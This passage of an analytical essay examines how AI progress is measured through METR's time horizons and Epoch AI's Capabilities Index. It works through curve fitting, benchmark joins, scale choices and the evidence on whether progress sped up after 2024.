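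Gregory Lewis, one of the critics Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in 2026 that exponential growth in horizons and linear growth in test scores are the same finding plotted on different scales. Across the models METR tested, the logarithm of the horizon rises almost linearly with the raw share of tasks solved, and each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points. A plot of raw scores over time therefore looks much like METR's plot of horizons on a logarithmic axis.

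The spread of task lengths explains the number. The tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or 16.7 doublings, so if they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of length would cover 6 per cent of them. When a horizon doubles, the success curve moves one doubling to the right and the score rises by about 6 points, except near the ends. The real tasks are spread a little less evenly, and Lewis finds a slight bend at a score of about 25 per cent.

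Lewis uses two successive Anthropic models to show the effect of treating minutes as units of ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the whole distance from zero to Opus 4.5, so one new version would count as a greater advance than all earlier AI progress combined. The same step is 1.3 doublings, which corresponds to about 8 points of raw score. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is unusually uncertain, with an interval that starts at 5.3 hours, barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5. On the 80 per cent horizon, the step is only about 40 per cent as large as all earlier progress. But any exponential trend measured in minutes will eventually produce similar comparisons.

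Lewis suggests that the exponential trend in time horizons may come from people more than from AI. A problem slightly beyond a person's ability may take them many times as long as one within it, and psychologists often model completion times as growing exponentially with the gap between a task's difficulty and a person's ability. Steady gains in a model's ability would then appear as exponential growth in its time horizon, which is measured in human time. On this view, a task's length also depends on who does it. Replacing METR's engineers with people twice as fast at everything would halve every horizon and leave the doubling time unchanged.

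Unlike raw score, however, time is a meaningful unit with a true zero. A four-hour task takes twice as long as a two-hour one, so human time is a ratio scale in Stevens's classification. The figure of 6 points per doubling depends on which tasks METR included. If METR added a hundred one-minute tasks, the models' scores and the number of points per doubling would change, but the horizons should stay roughly the same, provided the curve fits. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, and Cotra, who works at METR, considers human time the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive.

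Task length has a true zero, but it does not follow that model ability has one. Similarly, in Ballou's factory example, the logarithm of output and the share of time worked are both interval scales, but they measure different properties. A manager deciding which jobs to hand over has good reason to think in hours, but the claim that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable requires a further argument. Lewis considers whether economic value could link horizons to capability and finds the connection loose, because horizons rose from about one hour to five while METR's estimates of the effect on programmers' productivity ranged only from a 20 per cent loss to a 20 per cent gain.

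The two descriptions are no longer equivalent when extended beyond the tested tasks. A straight line in raw score ends at 100 per cent, while the exponential in human time implies success on tasks that take people weeks or months. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising almost linearly with log human time beyond 30 hours. If difficulty levelled off again there, a small gain in ability would move horizons from days to weeks, and if it rose steeply, horizons would stall even as models kept improving.

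## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its equal units

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines existing scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, by contrast, can place a model on its scale only by running it on tasks with known human times. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that in theory a 10-point gain is equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. If so, the ECI is an interval scale of general ability.

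A single benchmark can't supply such a scale, because it works only over a limited range. Most of its questions are typically of middling difficulty. A weak model answers almost none of them correctly. As models improve, their scores climb quickly through the middle, then level off when only the hardest questions remain, which gives an S-curve. Models far below the range all score near 0, and models far above it all score near 100, however much they differ in ability. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off for any fixed number of questions, in which varying their difficulty more widens the range but makes the benchmark less precise. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

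### One formula for every benchmark

The index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, with

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The index applies the item response model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each benchmark its own discrimination. Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no public results for single questions. One drawback is that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information.

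They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They used regularized least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted scores, plus a penalty on large parameter values. The penalty keeps the estimates from becoming extreme where there are few data.

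The scale's zero is a convention, as in the Rasch model. Its unit is also a convention, because doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the test of what a pronoun refers to, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The relative sizes of the gaps between models stay the same.

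The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* keeps the same curve but replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. The new fit assumes less scatter near the ends of the curve, with a fifth as much at an expected score of 99 per cent as at 50. Very high and very low scores therefore have more influence than they had under least squares, where a two-point miss counted equally at every score level. Epoch AI limits this influence by including only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent.

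Slopes differ widely between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, where the slope is 0.08, and about 13 on ARC-AGI, where it is 0.21.

### Joining two maths tests

Epoch AI's published scores on two tests are enough for a small version of the calculation. One test is a mock version of the AIME competition. The other is the original version of FrontierMath, a collection of much harder problems by professional mathematicians.

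| Model | Mock AIME | Logit | FrontierMath | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 6% | −2.75 | 0% | none |
| Kimi K2 | 33% | −0.71 | 2% | −3.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 69% | 0.80 | 7% | −2.59 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 1.90 | 25% | −1.10 |

If we give the mock AIME a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a model's capability equals its logit on that test. From Kimi K2 to GPT-5, capability rises by 2.61 and the FrontierMath logit rises by 2.79, so FrontierMath has a slope of 2.79/2.61, or 1.07. The FrontierMath logit would reach 0 at a capability 1.03 above GPT-5's, so its difficulty is 2.93. As a check, the formula predicts that Claude Opus 4.1 would score 9 per cent on FrontierMath, and it actually scored 7 per cent.

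A later model that scores 50 per cent on FrontierMath then has a capability of 2.93. That is 5.68 units above GPT-4o, even though FrontierMath is too hard to measure GPT-4o and the mock AIME would be nearly too easy for the later model.

The join between two benchmarks depends on where the models they share fall on the two curves. Only five models in the same data have scores on both the mock AIME and GSM8K, the school maths test. They score 82 to 92 per cent on GSM8K and 1 to 7 per cent on the mock AIME. A least-squares line through their logits slopes downward, as if better models did worse on the harder test. The full index avoids this problem because it fits all the benchmarks together, and tests of intermediate difficulty can connect the two.

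Joining two tests is also imprecise when they share few models. Costa examined seven models that METR had measured on both its older and its newer task set. One doubling of the old time horizon corresponded to about 1.2 doublings of the new one, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent stretch in the scale would take 23 to 31 shared models. In a joined index, such an error stretches or shrinks every distance that depends on the new test alone.

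### How the choice of curve sets distances

The sizes of the gaps depend on the logistic curve. The table compares two improvements on a single benchmark.

| Improvement | Percentage points | Logit | Probit | Log-log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 23 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 98% to 99.25% | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

The two improvements are equal on a logistic curve. The upper one is about 60 per cent as large as the lower on a probit curve, and about a twentieth as large on a straight line.

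These ratios don't carry over directly to a joined index, because the program would fit new slopes and difficulties for each curve, so the effect on the joined scale has to be calculated. For example, the factor of about 1.6 between logits and probits in the middle of a benchmark disappears with a change of unit. An improvement at the top of an easy benchmark may also fall in the middle of a harder one, where the curves differ less.

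The next table repeats the join of the mock AIME and FrontierMath with four curves. The unit is the distance from Kimi K2 to GPT-5. The last model is imaginary and scores 50 per cent on FrontierMath.

| Curve | GPT-4o to Kimi K2 | Kimi K2 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.78 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Probit | 0.71 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Log-log | 0.45 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 1 | 1.09 |

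The slopes have absorbed much of the difference between the logistic and probit curves, but the other two curves still give different results. If each step had taken a year, an analyst using the logistic curve would report that progress was half as fast in the last year as in the first, while one using a straight line would report that it was twice as fast.

The full index has many more benchmarks, which can reduce this disagreement, depending on whether the curve is symmetrical. Suppose two models score 60 and 80 per cent on one benchmark, and 20 and 40 per cent on the next harder one. Logistic, probit and straight-line curves treat the two halves of the score range alike, so they give both benchmarks the same slope. A log-log curve is not symmetrical. It puts the models 0.83 units apart on the easier benchmark and 0.56 on the harder one, so the harder benchmark gets a smaller slope, and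 the same rise in score on it counts for 1.47 times as much capability. After five such links between benchmarks, the factor is nearly seven. More benchmarks would then make the disagreement worse, and steady progress on the logistic scale would become rapid acceleration on the log-log scale.

Ho and colleagues tested one alternative to the sigmoid, a straight line clipped at 0 and 100 per cent. It fitted the scores as well, with an R² of 0.868 against the sigmoid's 0.864, and the two did similarly well in cross-validation. This is unsurprising because a suitably chosen clipped line is never more than 6 percentage points from a logistic curve, while the typical prediction error was about 10 points.

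Given this result, quality of fit is little reason to prefer logistic distances to straight-line ones. The result doesn't show that the trend would bend under the clipped line, though, because two curves that fit equally well can also give nearly the same trend. Checking this would require plotting the capabilities from both fits against time, but the published comparison covers only how well they predict scores. The clipped line is also symmetrical, so the test doesn't show what an asymmetrical curve, such as the log-log, would do.

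### Guessing and faulty questions

Benchmarks often have a floor above 0 or a ceiling below 100 per cent. Suppose three models take a test with four options per question, and their capabilities are 2 units below the test's difficulty, equal to it and 2 units above it. With guessing and a slope of 1, they score about 34, 62.5 and 91 per cent. An analyst who ignored the guessing and took logits of these scores would get steps of 1.18 and 1.81, so equal gains would look like acceleration. Epoch AI therefore corrects scores for guessing before fitting the curve.

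Epoch AI reports that a few older models scored between 13 and 15 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. They scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because they often failed to give their answers in the required format. Correcting for guessing makes their scores negative, and the current fit raises them to 0.1 per cent, so the index treats formatting failures as a lack of ability.

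Mislabelled questions create the opposite problem, because a model may get no credit for a correct answer. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. For the old version, Epoch AI puts the error rate at 43 per cent on the main set of problems and rescales the scores so that the highest attainable one, 57 per cent, counts as 100. This raises GPT-5's score from 25 to 44 per cent and the imaginary model's from 50 to 88 per cent.

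In the logistic version of the example, this correction lowers FrontierMath's difficulty from 2.93 to 2.11. It also increases the step from GPT-5 to the imaginary model from 0.39 to 0.72, a larger change than switching from a logistic to a log-log curve produces. The correction assumes that models never get credit on a faulty problem. If they sometimes do and the real ceiling is 65 per cent, the imaginary model's corrected score is 77 per cent instead of 88.

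Even when all of a new benchmark's questions are sound, few models do well on it at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

### Are ten points equally impressive everywhere?

Epoch AI attaches several caveats to its claim of equal steps. An ECI value is informative only when compared with other models' values. Values can shift when new results arrive, even for models whose own scores haven't changed. A specialised model may get a low value despite being very capable in its field. Other quantities that people care about need not rise linearly with ECI. When the index launched, for example, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

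At that rate, every 10 points multiplies the horizon by four. If a model at 150 has a horizon of two hours, going from 140 to 150 adds 90 minutes. If the same rule holds at lower scores, going from 100 to 110 adds about 21 seconds. The two gains are equal in ECI and in doublings but very different in minutes, so whether they are equally impressive depends on which of these measures a person cares about.

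People's reactions to new models don't clearly support the claim either. In a version of the fit with older data, Ho and colleagues put an early GPT-3 model at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump is more than 1.5 times the first, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change seem smaller, and they warn that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Both explanations are plausible, but if they are reasons to set aside people's impressions, those impressions can't be used as evidence for the scale.

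Lewis, who made a similar argument about METR's horizons, objects that the index's intervals come from its link function, the logistic curve. He compares the index to IQ. Test makers convert people's ranks into points on a normal curve, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, whatever the difference in intelligence. Replacing the logistic curve with one that has thinner tails would space the models differently, and an asymmetrical curve would skew the scale.

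The formula constrains the distances between scores somewhat, because it has to fit many benchmarks at once. But as Lewis points out, this depends on the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the scores would give little more than a ranking, as in Mokken's model. Unlike in the Rasch model, equal gains on the index also don't add equally to the log-odds of success on every benchmark, because the slopes vary. Ten points add 0.8 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 2.1 on ARC-AGI.

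Lewis concedes that the choice of link function is a fairly minor problem for the broad picture. Across models, ECI correlates at about 0.97 with simple rank, so charts of the two look much alike. This supports the general upward trend, but it is weak evidence about whether progress is steady, because the whole numbers from 1 to 100 also correlate at 0.97 with their squares, which rise by ever larger steps. Lewis's more basic objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the link function, is that equal gains in the tendency to answer benchmark questions correctly need not be equal gains in the abilities those questions are meant to test.

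*Messier* (2026), a collection of agents' results on individual tasks, supports ECI's ordering of models. A Rasch scale fitted to those results had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI across 74 models. A rank correlation ignores the distances between models, so it can't show whether ECI's steps are equal.

### Time horizons as outside support

Ho and colleagues checked their capability estimates against METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60 per cent of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon with an R² of 0.85, and the horizon doubled with each 0.19-unit increase in capability. Single benchmarks usually predicted it less well. The logit of the GPQA Diamond score gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models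 had both a FrontierMath score and a horizon.

This is good evidence that the index measures something that matters outside the original benchmarks, since METR's tasks were not among them. It is weaker evidence that the index has equal units. An R² of 0.85 leaves room for a considerable bend, since even the squares in the example have an R² of 0.94. Nguyen and Fithian also found that METR's chart is close to a chart of ability in log-odds, so a straight line between the two measures may show only that two scales built on the logit agree. If another link function were better, both scales could be distorted in the same way.

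Future comparisons will be less independent than the original one, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks it uses to calculate the index.

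## Whether AI progress sped up in 2024

On several measures, AI models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a steeper slope on the Epoch Capabilities Index indicates faster progress. Whether the slope gets steeper depends on how far apart the scale places the models, as well as on their order.

### A straight line against a line with one bend

Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted a straight line to their scores, and then a line that may bend once:

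$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\; t-\tau).$$

Here t is the release date and τ is the date of the bend. The slope is b before the bend and b + c after it. A program tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest squared errors.

| | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
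| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

A similar fit to METR's time horizons put a bend in October 2024, with growth 40 per cent faster afterwards.

A line that may bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and the BIC, two scores that penalise each extra constant. Lower scores are better. On the AIC, the bent line scored 43.6 and the straight line 48.8; on the BIC, they scored 47.0 and 50.4. The AIC gap corresponds to an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of the bend, but the usual correction for small samples cuts that to about 4. Both scores also count τ, the date of the bend, as one ordinary constant, although trying thousands of dates gives the line more chances to fit noise. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line scored better 90 per cent of the time on the AIC and about 80 per cent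 on the BIC.

The best score rose from 109.0 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 13 points a year. It gained only 1.5 points over the next 13 months, then rose by about 17 points a year until November 2025. The slope of 8.3 before the bend is therefore an average of a fast stretch and a near standstill. Epoch AI warns that index scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the early rise may be partly an error, but the pause after GPT-4 still accounts for much of the bend.

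### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) repeated the test with more measures and more kinds of curve.

| Measure | How Epoch AI prepared it | Faster progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | Usual scores, plus one for GPT-3.5 from March 2022 | Yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Natural logarithm of the horizon | Yes |
| Maths index | Item response model of single questions from several maths tests | Yes |
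| WeirdML index | Similar model, after correcting for guessing and for ceilings | No |

The eight candidates were a straight line, a line that may bend, two separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that steepen gradually. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer. Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the early data, scored its forecasts for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated this. A flexible curve that only fits past noise does badly on this test.

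Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best forecasts overall on the three measures that sped up. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. The conclusion held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that spread progress evenly over the days between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. But on individual measures, several of the gradually steepening curves also forecast well.

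WeirdML followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not improve scores on it, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to detect. The three other measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much for abilities that are harder to check.

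### The trend up to November 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the record-setting non-reasoning models. The index rose by 14 points a year among reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and by 6 points a year among non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

The lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models help explain why the 90 per cent range for the bend ends in August 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line when o1-mini appeared, and would meet it in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that forces the two parts to join will therefore tend to put the bend months before the release of the models that caused it.

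Reasoning models cannot be the whole explanation, though. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, and then by 11.1 points in the following year. A single trend line of 6 points a year hides this change. The score for the first GPT-4 is uncertain by about five points either way, but an error of that size would not explain all of the difference.

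The reasoning line, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168, and the 90 per cent interval for the next record is about 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line.

One high score is weak evidence of a second speed-up, particularly as the index itself changed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the index switched to a Bayesian fit on 4 November 2026, after the September trend and just before the new record. The new fit counts a perfect score as 99.9 per cent, which has a logit of 6.9. A cut-off of 99 per cent would give 4.6. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) found that this choice affects the results.

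### What a smooth change of scale does to a bend

Suppose x(t) is ability on one scale and y = g(x(t)) is the same ability on another, where g is smooth and always rising. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = g'(x)\,\frac{dx}{dt}.$$

At a sharp bend the slope of x changes but its value does not, so g′(x) is the same just before and just after. It cancels from the ratio:

$$\frac{(dy/dt)_{\text{after}}}{(dy/dt)_{\text{before}}} = \frac{(dx/dt)_{\text{after}}}{(dx/dt)_{\text{before}}}.$$

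If progress speeds up by a factor of 1.85 at a sharp bend on one scale, it speeds up by the same factor there on every smooth transform of that scale. A smooth transform therefore cannot create or remove such a bend.

This holds only at the bend. Suppose the logit of a model's success rate on a task rises by 0.5 a year until it reaches 0, and by 1 a year after that. The table compares the gain after the bend with the gain over an equal period before it.

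| Period on each side | Logit | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.00 | 1.65 | 10.11 |
| 1 year | 2.00 | 1.89 | 4.37 |
| 1 month | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.13 |
| 1 day | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Over two years, progress seems to have sped up by 65 per cent when measured in success rates and tenfold when measured in odds, although the trend has the same bend on every scale.

Gradual curvature, however, can disappear when scores are transformed. Take yearly index scores of 104, 108, 116 and 132, which rise by 4, 8 and 16 points. Subtracting 100 and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, a steady rise of 1 a year. The reverse transform turns steady progress into acceleration. Each of the five gradually steepening curves would become a straight line on some scale.

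The derivation would settle the matter if the data showed a sharp bend, but 17 records over four years are too few to distinguish a sharp bend from a gradual one. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. If this one was gradual, it would become roughly steady progress on a scale where each point below about 127 counts for 1.85 times as much as each point above it, with a smooth transition between the two. That is a large distortion but not an absurd one, since replacing the logistic curve with a straight line in the small join of two maths tests changed the relative size of two steps by a factor of four.

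### A seam where benchmarks are joined

The derivation also requires g to be smooth. If the scale itself has a corner, the measured ratio of slopes is

$$\frac{g'_{\text{above}}}{g'_{\text{below}}}\times\text{the true ratio},$$

where "above" and "below" refer to the two sides of the corner. Steady progress would then bend as the best models passed that point. Gregory Lewis, whose objections to the index and to time horizons came up earlier, suspects that both scales have such a corner where older, easier tests give way to newer, harder ones.

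Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. Lewis calculates that the newer benchmarks discriminate about 1.5 times as strongly as the older ones, or about twice as strongly when the fit has no penalty on large values.

A difference in discrimination between benchmarks does not by itself distort the index, because the fit gives each benchmark its own slope. Suppose the log-odds of success rise at constant rates of 1 a year on old tests of knowledge and 2 a year on new tests of reasoning. From the results of models that take both kinds of test, the fit can estimate that the new tests are twice as steep and divide gains on them by 2, so the index rises steadily. But if the penalty holds the ratio of slopes down to 1.5, the index rises by 2/1.5, or 1.33 a year, once the new tests take over, which is a false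 speed-up of a third. Correcting for a false speed-up of that size would reduce the measured factor from 1.85 to about 1.4. The true ratio of slopes is unknown, though, and the few models that took both old and new tests may give a poor estimate of it.

METR's task set also has two parts. Roughly the easiest quarter consists of single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer tasks. Lewis finds that raw scores started to rise faster at about 25 per cent, close to the boundary between the two parts. METR fits one slope per model to all its tasks, so the fit does not correct for a difference between the parts.

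Longer tasks may discriminate more strongly because they require many steps to go right. If the success rate on a single step rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its log-odds rise by 0.75. On a task with ten independent steps, success rises from 35 to 60 per cent and the log-odds rise by 1.02, or 1.37 times as much. METR's chart closely follows ability in log-odds, so steady improvement on single steps could look nearly 40 per cent faster once the longer tasks determined the estimate. That is about the size of the measured speed-up. The speed-up would be an artefact only if the log-odds on single steps are the right measure of ability, and someone who cares about finishing whole tasks has little reason to think they are.

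Two measures of AI ability would not confirm each other if both switched from simple tests to long or reasoning-heavy ones at a similar level of ability, because the same leading models would reach the switch in both at about the same time. Suppose each measure has a 30 per cent chance of showing a false bend in its trend. Both would show one 9 per cent of the time if the causes were independent, but 30 per cent of the time if they shared a single cause.

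The other two measures also fit this account loosely. Most of the maths index comes from tests released since 2024, and Lewis estimates that its one older test discriminates 30 to 40 per cent less than the others. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it has no join between older and newer tests, and its trend shows no bend. But its restrictions on attempts and tools could explain the lack of a bend equally well.

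If the apparent speed-up came from a change in the scale at a fixed score, models that reached that score later should also appear to speed up when they did. In Epoch AI's data, the best score among models with downloadable weights reached 127.7 in July 2024, close to the score at which the leading models had appeared to speed up. It had risen by 18.7 points in the previous 17 months, and it rose by 17.5 in the next 17. If the scale inflated gains above 127 by a factor of 1.85, these models' real rate of progress must have nearly halved just as they passed that score. That is possible, since they had been catching up from a low base, but the steady rise is evidence against a simple change in the scale at that score. It also suggests that whatever sped up the leading models did not speed up every part of the field.

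### The case for a real speed-up

Reasoning models are a plausible cause of any speed-up. According to Epoch AI, within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning after pretraining, use more computation on each answer and have models write out their reasoning, which makes it hard to say which change mattered most. Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

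Comparing models released at nearly the same time provides evidence that doesn't depend on fitting a trend. In the September 2026 data, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 and the version of GPT-4o released a month earlier scored 129.4, a gap of 13.3 points. Even if the scale inflates gaps in that range by a factor of 1.85, the difference is still 7.2 points, or about ten months of progress at the rate before the bend. Reasoning therefore brought a substantial gain on these benchmarks. The comparison can't show whether later progress was also faster, because a single large gain would raise the trend without making it steeper.

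Ho and colleagues also tested whether their method can detect a speed-up. They simulated models whose progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks grew harder at a steady rate. From the simulated scores they estimated each model's ability, fitted a line with one bend and checked whether the ratio of its slopes passed a threshold. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling within two to three months if progress sped up for all models. Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long.

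In simulations with steady progress, the method still reported a speed-up 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. Even if it detected every real speed-up, a positive result would multiply the odds of a real speed-up by only 1/0.38, or 2.6. On the real data, Ho and colleagues found a bend in April 2024 and a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of 2. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. The simulations did not test Lewis's objection, because the simulated benchmarks became steadily harder without changing the kind of ability they tested.

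There is good evidence that reasoning models brought a large gain, at least in maths and programming. The evidence that progress became lastingly faster is weaker, because the measures that agree are based on much of the same material and may be distorted in the same way.

Researchers could get better evidence by running many models, from GPT-3.5 to today's leaders, on the same wide range of tasks and recording how each model does on each task. Each kind of task should include easy and hard examples, so that the scores of stronger models don't depend on different kinds of task from those of weaker ones. The set should also include work that programs cannot easily check. If the leading models really sped up, their progress would steepen at about the same date on each kind of task that the new training affected. If the apparent speed-up came from the scale moving from one kind of task to another,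 strong and weak models would steepen at the same score but on different dates, and the steepening would disappear when researchers analysed each kind of task separately.
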